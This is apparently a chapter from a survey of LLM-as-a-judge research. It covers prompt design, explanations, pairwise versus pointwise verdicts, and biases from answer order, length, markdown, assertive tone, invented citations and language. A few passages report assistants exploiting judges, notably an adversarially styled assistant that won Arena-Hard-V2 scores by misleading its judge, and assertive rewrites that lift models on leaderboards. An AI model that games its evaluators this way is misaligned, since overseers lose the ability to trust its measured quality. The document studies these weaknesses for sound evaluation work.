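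Another preamble, which cast the model as a careful, paid human evaluator, also lowered the correlations when the model gave only a score. Its effect when the model explained its rating afterwards is unknown, because the four published figures are identical to those from the temperature test at 0.7, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

These results concern the role given to a judge and provide little evidence about judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Even with the HHH preamble, which describes how the model itself should behave, the model was rating summaries for qualities such as coherence. Telling a judge that it is "happy to help with almost anything" may not help it recognise harmful answers.

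### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs

Lee and colleagues tested prompt components on helpfulness and harmlessness, with the largest PaLM 2 model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge agreed with humans on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. "Base" and "Detailed" are the short and long preambles described earlier.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
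| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, explanation | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, explanation | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, explanation, 1 example | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
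| Detailed, explanation, 2 examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

The best prompt for helpfulness scored 1.3 points higher than the base prompt. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 points in their text, but the figures in their table, 69.4% and 72.1%, differ by 2.7.

Even the larger figure is modest, and part of these gains could be due to chance. If two prompts led to different verdicts on one in ten of 3,500 pairs, the difference between their scores would have a 95% margin of error of about one point either way. Choosing the best of ten prompts and measuring it on the same pairs also slightly overstates how good it is.

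Asking for an explanation with the base preamble raised agreement by 1.3 points for helpfulness and 1.2 for harmlessness. It made almost no difference with the detailed preamble. With the detailed preamble and two examples, it lowered agreement on harmlessness from 71.6% to 69.2%, slightly below the plain base prompt.

A detailed preamble on its own helped with judging summaries but made little difference to judging helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues suggested that these two qualities are easier to grasp than the quality of a summary, which their preamble described in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. This supports the view that a capable model needs little instruction, but the test measures agreement with workers who mostly had no detailed definition either, so it cannot show whether a better definition would have produced better verdicts.

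Examples raised agreement only for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues thought the judge might already understand the other two tasks well enough that examples would distract it. To check whether they had just chosen a poor example, they tried ten random ones for summaries, and none beat the prompt without examples.

The harmlessness examples may have helped simply by clarifying which response to name. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", which could easily lead a judge to name the *safer* response, and the examples correct this. If that is why they helped, a clearer ending might achieve the same gain without examples, but Lee and colleagues did not test one.

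The explanations were sometimes poor. In one published case about summaries, the judge began with "Summary 2 is better" and then gave its reasons, including a false claim that the other summary described the writer's girlfriend as a college graduate. When the verdict comes first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it.

Small gains in agreement may still be useful for training. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues trained one model on labels from the base prompt (76.1% agreement) and another on labels from the detailed prompt with explanations (78.0%). Human evaluators preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a statistical adjustment for length.

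### Sampling several explanations

Averaging over several explanations, which might correct for a misleading one, did not improve agreement when Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries with the detailed prompt. Agreement was 78.0% with a single explanation at temperature zero. With 16 sampled explanations, it was 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and fell steadily to 72.8% at 1.0.

Using 4 samples instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 points. If random variation between explanations had been the main problem, 16 samples should have done noticeably better than 4. Lee and colleagues suspected that higher temperatures produced worse explanations, and averaging can't fix that if most of the explanations are poor. In one example at temperature 1.0, the judge credited the wrong summary with mentioning a diagnosis.

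By contrast, Bai and colleagues, in their work on Constitutional AI, found that averaging over five pieces of reasoning helped slightly. The benefit may depend on the model and the task. Lee and colleagues did not test the method on helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Reading the whole distribution of verdicts

An explanation can also remove information from a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of reading a judge's output. One takes the most probable verdict or score, as researchers do when they read only the text. The other averages the options, weighted by their probabilities. They tested both methods with GPT-4o and three small open models on RewardBench and MT-bench, with and without asking for a brief explanation before the verdict.

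The weighted average was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. For single-answer ratings, this is largely because it breaks ties. For example, two answers may both have a most probable score of 7 but averages of 7.3 and 6.8. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the weighted average was right on 72% of those.

When a judge compares two answers in both orders and its verdicts conflict, averaging its probabilities can help pick a winner. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Its written verdicts are A and then B, which many researchers would count as a tie, but the average probability is 0.65, so A wins. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B explained its verdicts and could declare ties, averaging the probabilities before choosing raised its accuracy on RewardBench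 from 56.7% to 73.1%.

The next table gives the accuracy of pairwise verdicts based on these averages. The safety questions in RewardBench come closest to testing harmlessness. The MT-bench pairs are only those on which the human raters all agreed.

| Judge | Safety, with explanation | Safety, without | MT-bench, with explanation | MT-bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
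| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 72.7% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 74.2% | 55.5% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

The small models needed the explanation. Without it, GPT-4o did slightly better on safety and slightly worse on MT-bench, while Prometheus, a model trained to evaluate answers, fell well below chance on MT-bench. When a judge instead scored each answer, either one at a time or in pairs, leaving out the explanation usually improved accuracy.

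Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from explanations to a narrowing of the model's distribution over verdicts. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities in Constitutional AI because of the same effect. For GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. A verdict split 69% to 31% has a standard deviation of 0.46, so GPT-4o was close to certain about most pairs even without an explanation, which limits how much its probabilities could add.

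These results seem to contradict the advice of Chiang and Lee, but the two studies used explanations differently. Chiang and Lee averaged scores over 20 outputs, each with its own explanation, so the average reflected some of the variation between explanations. Wang and colleagues used a single explanation per prompt and tried only one wording of the request in each setting. Developers who need soft labels for training have more reason to avoid a single explanation than developers who need only the verdict.

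### Comparing procedures across many judges

A prompt that helps one model can hinder another, so a test with a single judge model is a weak basis for general advice. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 pairwise comparison procedures on 25 open models. Six came from LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction.

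LLMBar has an adversarial set of difficult answer pairs. In one, the instruction is to find the most common word in a sentence. One answer correctly lists three tied words without any explanation, while the other wrongly names "humans" in a full and confident sentence.

In the simplest LLMBar procedure, the judge gives a direct verdict, under rules about output format and avoiding bias. In another, it writes an explanation before the verdict. In a third, it first writes up to three questions about what makes a good answer to the specific request, and in a fourth it writes its own answer to use as a reference. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 models; guessing would score 50%. InstruSum consists of summaries written to specific requirements.

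| Procedure | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Explanation first | 73.6% | 53.6% | 70.2% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Vote over nine explanations | 74.9% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Own questions first | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Own answer first | 76.2% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
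| Own questions and answer | 76.6% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| Each answer analysed alone, then compared | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Each quality judged in a separate run | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |

Asking for an explanation slightly reduced accuracy. Having the judge write its own questions and answer helped, mainly on the adversarial pairs, probably because this directed the judge to what the request required. For the painkiller question, a judge might write "Does the answer state the daily maximum?", which favours answer A, or "Does the answer avoid giving medical advice?", which favours B. Because the judge writes part of the criterion, a researcher should read the questions before trusting the verdicts.

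Judging qualities such as accuracy, fluency and safety separately gave the best results on MT-bench and the natural LLMBar pairs, but scored 42.3% on the adversarial LLMBar pairs. A wrong answer that reads well can win on several qualities and lose on only one. A helpfulness prompt that lists many factors without ranking them could have the same problem.

More elaborate prompts from popular leaderboards did not help either. With GPT-4o, the direct prompt averaged 85.7%, while the prompts from three leaderboards averaged between 81.1% and 83.0%. The leaderboard prompts did better on MT-bench but much worse on the adversarial pairs, so a developer who had tested only on MT-bench would have chosen one of them.

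The choice of model mattered far more than the procedure. Average accuracy ranged from about 50% to 84% across the models and from 61% to 68% across the procedures. The models' ranking with the direct prompt was almost identical to their ranking averaged over all procedures (rank correlation 0.98).

Liu, Shi and colleagues found that weaker models tended to gain more from the best procedure. Mistral-7B could gain 9.4 points on average, compared with 3.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. These figures are somewhat inflated because they reflect the best of 14 alternatives for each model and dataset, chosen after the results were known. None of the four datasets measures harmlessness, so the study provides little evidence about which procedure would suit that criterion.

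The study also seems to conflict with the work of Wang and colleagues, where explanations helped small models a lot. The two studies used different prompts and different pairs, and the bias rules in LLMBar's direct prompt may have provided some of the benefit of an explanation.

### Judges trained to reason

Developers have trained many newer models to produce long reasoning before they reply, so asking such a judge for an explanation may be redundant.

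Reasoning seems to help more than examples do. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Adding seven examples to the prompt without reasoning improved accuracy by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from turning reasoning on, and required 4.5 times as much computation. The judges with reasoning on also changed their verdicts less often when an answer became longer without becoming better.

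The gain from reasoning again depends on the size of the model. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images on several criteria, found that reasoning helped smaller models more. Models with about 30 billion parameters gained little, and one did slightly worse on open-ended tasks. The benefits were greater where the judge could check the reasoning in an answer, which is seldom possible with advice on a family quarrel.

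Training can narrow this difference. *J1* (2025) describes judges trained to reason through reinforcement learning, with extra reward for giving the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, was still better on tasks with checkable answers, but J1 did better on tasks without them, and judging helpfulness is often such a task.

Feng and colleagues came closest to testing whether the newest judges need a request for an explanation. Their standard prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict, and in a follow-up they told the same judges to give only the verdict. On the easy pairs, this generally made judges, including many of the strong ones, less consistent. On the hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. Consistency here meant agreement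 between a judge's own verdicts and ratings, so these results cannot show whether the explanations made the judges more accurate. A researcher could test that by giving one reasoning model the same pairs with and without the request and comparing both sets of verdicts with human choices.

Detailed instructions can make reasoning models stricter judges without changing their accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate sentences and classify 600 answers to questions as accurate or not. Prompt design rarely changed how accurate the classifications were, but detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points. A stricter judge can be just as accurate as a lenient one if it rejects as many additional good answers as bad ones. For harmlessness, accepting a harmful answer and rejecting a harmless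 one have very different consequences, so a developer should count these errors separately.

An assistant can learn to mislead judges even when it is trained with a judge that reasons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and used them to train assistants. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a reference judge whose verdicts the researchers treated as correct. An assistant trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to exploit that judge's errors. An assistant trained with a reasoning judge also scored well with the reference judge, but its high scores on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of assistants' answers, came from an adversarial writing style that misled the judges.

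## Whether comparing two answers is more reliable than rating each

In Chiang and Lee's first study, models rated one story at a time. To conclude from this that a model can also compare two answers well, one must assume that it applies the same standard in both tasks and that adding a second answer doesn't change which features affect its judgment. The ratings must also distinguish between answers of similar quality, which the study did not test.

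Researchers can check these assumptions by having one judge do both tasks. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term "score-comparison inconsistency" for cases where a judge's scores for two answers disagree with its direct comparison of them. Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 judges, scores and comparisons agreed on 46.2% to 77.7% of pairs of clearly different quality. On pairs of similar quality, the best judge reached only 41.5%. Ties probably explain much of the mismatch, because a judge may give two good answers the same score and still prefer one of them. Even so, a judge's good ratings are weak evidence that it compares similar answers well.

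### The case for comparison

When a judge rates answers separately, a 7 has to mean the same thing for every answer. Comparing two answers requires no scale and can reveal a difference too small to change a score. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that earlier research found comparisons tend to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgments.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that all four OpenAI judges they tested on MT-bench matched human verdicts more often when comparing answers than when rating them separately. GPT-4o matched 69.4% of verdicts with comparisons and 52.3% with ratings, and the other three did 5 to 13 points better with comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, however, did 12.6 points better with ratings.

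Some of the advantage of comparisons came from how the researchers read the ratings. They used whole numbers, so two answers with the same score counted as a tie, which was wrong whenever people had chosen a winner. On 358 chat questions from RewardBench, they instead used probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie. GPT-4o then scored 93.9% with comparisons and 90.2% with ratings. The answer pairs also differed from the earlier ones, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the averages alone. Comparisons still did better for all four judges tested.

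### Distracting features

When two answers are about equally good, an irrelevant difference can decide which one wins. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often this happens. They recorded which of two MT-bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They told that model to leave facts, figures and even mistakes unchanged. They counted the verdict as flipped if the rewritten answer then won.

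Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and ratings in about 9%. The three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges did not reliably flip less often. Llama 3.3 70B flipped 37.8% of its comparisons, while Llama 3.2 3B flipped 32.8%.

Some of these flips may have been reasonable. Weak models wrote many of the original answers, and a rewrite could have made them clearer as well as more confident. The researchers also report no control that rewords the answers without changing their style. Such a control would show how many verdicts change from rewording alone.

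Their other experiment largely avoids the first problem. It used 400 prompts, each containing a question and three formatting requirements that a program could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only the formatting. When both answers met every requirement, the judges rated them equally 84.6% to 93.2% of the time, but in comparisons they called a tie only 2.4% to 7.3% of the time, although the prompt offered that option.

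A judge that gave every answer the same score would also pass this test, so Tripathi and colleagues added answers that broke one, two or three requirements. Comparing and rating both usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially if that answer had broken only one or two requirements, but barely changed the accuracy of ratings.

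An assistant could exploit this weakness to climb a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, these models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on ratings. However, the researchers used only open models from two families as judges, and they did not test harmlessness or judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

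### Why comparisons can be both stable and easily distracted

These results are compatible with the tests described earlier, in which rewording the prompt changed fewer pairwise verdicts than ratings on a five-point scale. Those tests changed the instruction, while Tripathi and colleagues changed the answers. A judge that always chose the more assertive answer would give the same verdict under every wording of the prompt, but would be wrong whenever the other answer was better.

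A simple model shows how both results can arise. Suppose a judge forms an impression of each answer on a continuous scale and rounds it to a whole number when asked for a rating.

| Case | Impressions of A and B | Ratings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality; A more assertive | 6.3 and 6.0 | 6 and 6 | A wins |
| A slightly better | 6.3 and 6.0 | 6 and 6 | A wins |
| A slightly better; stricter prompt | 5.5 and 5.2, rounded down | 5 and 5 | A wins |

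In the first two cases, the comparison picks up a difference of 0.3 that rounding removes. This helps if the answers differ in quality and does harm if they differ only in tone. In the third case, the stricter prompt lowers both ratings but leaves the comparison unchanged.

Rounding may explain part of the 9% figure for ratings. Tripathi and colleagues describe their ratings both as whole numbers and as weighted averages, but the frequent ties suggest they used whole numbers. If so, a developer who switches to weighted averages to detect smaller differences may lose some of the resistance to distraction.

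### Analysing each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues found that ratings were more accurate than comparisons on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. Rounding cannot explain this result, because they used weighted averages for the ratings. They suggest that comparing answers draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare, as when an interviewer picks the more fluent speaker over the better engineer.

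Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led the judge to choose the worse answer and found that 64 accurately described that answer's weaknesses. They therefore developed PREPAIR, in which the judge first assesses each answer in a separate run, without seeing the other. It then sees both answers with both assessments and chooses one.

In one case, a user asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers directly and explained its choice, it preferred the list for its breadth. With PREPAIR, it chose the vacuum cleaner, noting that the user had asked for a single example.

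The table shows how often each method matched the human verdict.

| Judge | Adversarial: ratings | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: PREPAIR | MT-bench: ratings | MT-bench: comparison | MT-bench: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
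| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

The three weaker judges lost accuracy on adversarial pairs when they compared the answers directly, and PREPAIR recovered most or all of that loss. On MT-bench, it made almost no difference for two judges and lowered accuracy by about 3 points for the other two. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on the adversarial pairs, to 70.8%, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the model's direct comparisons, 48.6% and 61.4%.

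The separate runs seem to matter more than the written assessments. When GPT-3.5 assessed each answer in turn with both in the prompt, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was only 37.6%. Separate runs take more compute, but a developer can reuse each assessment in every comparison involving that answer.

GPT-4o scored only 1.9 points lower on the adversarial pairs when it compared answers than when it rated each one, so newer judges may gain little from PREPAIR on pairs like these. This inference calls for caution, because Tripathi and colleagues found that their larger judges were distracted about as often as their smaller ones.

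### Winners between similar answers

Yagubyan also had his two judges rate each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The mean scores of the two answers to a question differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across all the questions, neither model's answers scored significantly higher, yet the judges usually named a winner when comparing answers. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate differences or show ones that don't exist.

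He attributes this to forced choice, but both of his prompts allowed a tie. The judges rarely chose one, and a tie was the most common verdict in only 3 of 58 combinations of judge and question.

The answers may still have differed in quality despite the small gaps in their ratings. Average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, so a better answer had little room to score higher. The significance test was also for whether one model's answers scored higher overall, so gaps in opposite directions would cancel out.

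Repeated ratings can reveal small gaps on single questions. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of

√2 × 0.60 / √50 ≈ 0.12.

A gap of 0.36 is three times that standard error, so some of the winners may have been slightly better by the judge's own scores. With one rating per answer, the standard error is about 0.85, which is too large to detect that gap.

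A developer can drop a tied pair from the training data or label it 0.5, which trains the reward model to score both answers equally. Forcing the judge to choose produces a label of 1, which trains the reward model to prefer one of them. If the judge keeps choosing the more assertive of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to reward assertiveness.

### Equally harmless answers

Ties are probably especially common for harmlessness, because a polite refusal and a safe, informative reply may both be completely harmless. For this reason, Lee and colleagues had people rate the harmlessness of each answer separately, but their model judge still had to pick one answer in each pair when it labelled harmlessness for training.

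Comparing answers for harmlessness gets harder as assistants improve, because fewer pairs contain exactly one harmful answer. If a share h of an assistant's answers are harmless, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the probability that exactly one is harmful is 2h(1 − h). In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, h was 64% before training and 88% after training on the judge's labels, so exactly one answer would be harmful in 46% of pairs before training and 21% after. The real shares are probably lower, since two answers to the same dangerous request tend to be both harmless or both harmful. In most of the other pairs after training, both answers are harmless, and a forced choice must rest on slight differences in risk or on something else, such as tone.

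Feng and colleagues' results fit this account. On the pairs of clearly different quality, the scores and comparisons of 12 of 13 judges agreed least often on safety questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they agreed on only 30.7% of safety pairs, compared with 69% to 77% on other kinds of question. Yet swapping the order of the answers produced conflicting verdicts on just 9.7% of the safety pairs. The model seems to have had steady preferences that its scores did not reflect, perhaps because it gave many safe answers the same score.

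A developer could first have the judge mark each answer as harmless or harmful in a separate run. If only one answer is harmful, the other wins. If both are harmful, comparing them is useful because one may be worse, as instructions for making a weapon are worse than a rude remark. If both are harmless, the pair gets no harmlessness label. The first step is the weak point because a single wrong mark can reverse the label or discard a pair that should have had one.

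### Circular preferences

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen if each answer has one score, because the scores put the answers in order. Guessing at random would produce a cycle like this 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of three verdicts are circular.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers from sets of three answers to the same instruction. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the resulting probabilities, and counted an average above 50% as a win. They found contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, on 0.25% to 2.9% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, contradictions were most common when the three assistants that wrote the answers were similar in ability.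 In a smaller test, Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 10.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.

When Xu and colleagues treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, the contradiction rates were higher, at 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates include cases where a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Such verdicts can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. Letting GPT-4-Turbo declare ties itself also increased contradictions in three of four counts, so a tie option can make verdicts harder to turn into a ranking.

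A judge that rarely produces cycles may still be inaccurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely produced them when the tie threshold wasn't used, even though position bias affected more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that after averaging offset the effect of answer order, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined its verdicts.

The cycles mostly disappeared when results were combined across many instructions. Among 20 assistants, Xu and colleagues found no three that beat one another in a circle when they showed the answers in both orders and repeated each comparison. Rankings based on win rates against a single opponent still depended on the choice of opponent, and only 61% of assistants kept their place on average when it changed. Comparing every assistant with every other avoids this dependence, and it brought the ranking slightly closer to that of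 human voters on Chatbot Arena.

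## Order, length and style as sources of error

Tripathi and colleagues found that a more assertive tone can make a model prefer an answer that would otherwise lose. Other researchers have found similar effects for the order of the answers, their length and formatting, invented citations, apologies and the language of an answer. Researchers usually test for these effects by changing one feature, keeping the content the same and counting how many verdicts change.

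### Order

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of position bias in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-bench twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
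| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt already told the models not to let order or the assistants' names influence them, but this wasn't enough. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its preference had been for the label "Assistant A". Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call about four times as expensive.

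*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported that the order of the answers could change results significantly. It proposed having the judging model explain before scoring and collecting several scores for each answer in both positions.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers in pairs from LLMBar and found that the more accurate of eight judges changed far fewer verdicts (correlation −0.96). Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of order only on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. A judge's resistance to order may not carry over to other datasets, since no judge was the most accurate on every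 dataset they tested.

The order of the answers still seems to affect verdicts when the answers differ. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran GPT-4o on LLMBar with the answers in both orders. Counting conflicting verdicts as ties lowered its agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3%. LLMBar has no ties, and a single run should be right on about half of the pairs where the two orders conflict, so a fall of 11 points implies conflicts on roughly 22% of pairs. Soumik also gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. However, identical texts are easy to recognise, so this test may miss order effects that appear when answers differ.

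Long reasoning may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position had almost no effect on models that reasoned at length before answering, and that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters were generally the most affected. But the study covers position bias in general, such as the effect of the order of answer options, and does not focus on judges comparing two assistants.

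### Averaging the two orders

The standard correction is to run each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The single verdicts conflict, because the judge chooses A and then B. The average for A is

(0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55,

so A wins narrowly. Answer B gets 0.60 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, an average of 0.45. Whichever answer comes first gets 0.65 on average, and averaging gives each answer one turn with that advantage.

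The average hides how strongly order affected the verdict. All three judges below would produce the same label.

| A shown first | A shown second | Average for A | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | A both times |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | A, then B |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | A, then B |

The first judge slightly but consistently prefers A, while the third mostly chooses whichever answer comes first. A researcher who stores only the average cannot tell these two judges apart.

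Averaging can also weaken a real preference. Suppose order shifts the judge's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a fixed amount. If A's quality is worth +2, and A gains 4 in first place and loses 4 in second, then

A first: σ(2 + 4) ≈ 0.998

A second: σ(2 − 4) ≈ 0.119

average: about 0.56.

Without the effect of order, the probability would be σ(2), or 0.88. The average still favors the right answer, but a reward model trained on this label would learn a much smaller difference than it should. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.88 if the effect of order is constant.

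Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, in which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any conflict counts as a tie. Whether this helps depends on the data. On 400 MT-bench pairs, where human raters could also call a tie, Soumik found that the rule raised agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 3 points or less for four other judges. On LLMBar, the rule lowered agreement for all five judges because it discarded correct verdicts that the judge gave in only one order.

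Zheng and colleagues also suggested randomizing the order of the answers, which needs only one run per pair. Over many requests, order then affects both assistants about equally, though individual labels still contain the errors it causes.

### Length

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then placed the new list before the original, so the answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. All three judges had correctly called a tie between identical answers, so passing that easier test did not mean a judge would resist padding.

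Yang and colleagues measured length bias by padding answers with one fixed, innocuous passage. The bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. As with order, the stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained.

Judges also differ in the direction of the bias. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other to nearly three times its length without adding any facts. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so a judge with no bias would score zero.

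| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The two small negative scores for length could be due to chance, because they are based on only 50 pairs. All five judges recognised when extra length was useful, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

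These differences make general advice risky. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. That might correct Llama 3.3 70B's preference for long answers, but it could strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short ones. None of the methods Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge.

### Formatting, citations, tone and language

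Headings and lists can make an answer more helpful by making it easier to use. Soumik therefore had two people compare 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap seems too large for readability to explain, although two people are a small sample. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

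Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested a wider range of features on six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They counted how many verdicts stayed the same after each change, and how many stayed the same when they reran the prompt unchanged. The table shows the least and most stable judge in each test. The first three rows come from factual questions and the rest from preference data.

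| Change | Least stable judge | Most stable judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (factual questions) | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Longer wording | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| Emotional tone | 65.1% | 80.4% |
| None (preference data) | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| Order of the answers | 56.6% | 83.2% |
| Invented citation | 66.2% | 86.5% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 61.0% | 79.1% |

The rows without a change are the baseline for the others. GPT-4-Turbo kept 81.8% of its verdicts when the order changed and 85.6% when nothing did, so order accounts for about 4 points. ChatGPT kept 56.6% when the order changed and 90.6% when nothing did, a difference of 34 points.

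No judge was the most resistant to every bias. Claude 3.5 was the most resistant to the effects of order and invented citations, but the least resistant to claims about what most people prefer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in later models. Most of the judges it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were vulnerable to several of 12 biases.

Judges may also prefer their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion about self-preference.

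The language of an answer can matter too. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. For example, a judge that was right 85% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would have a 15-point preference for English.

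Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English, but the judges disagreed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model built for judging, almost always favoured the other language.

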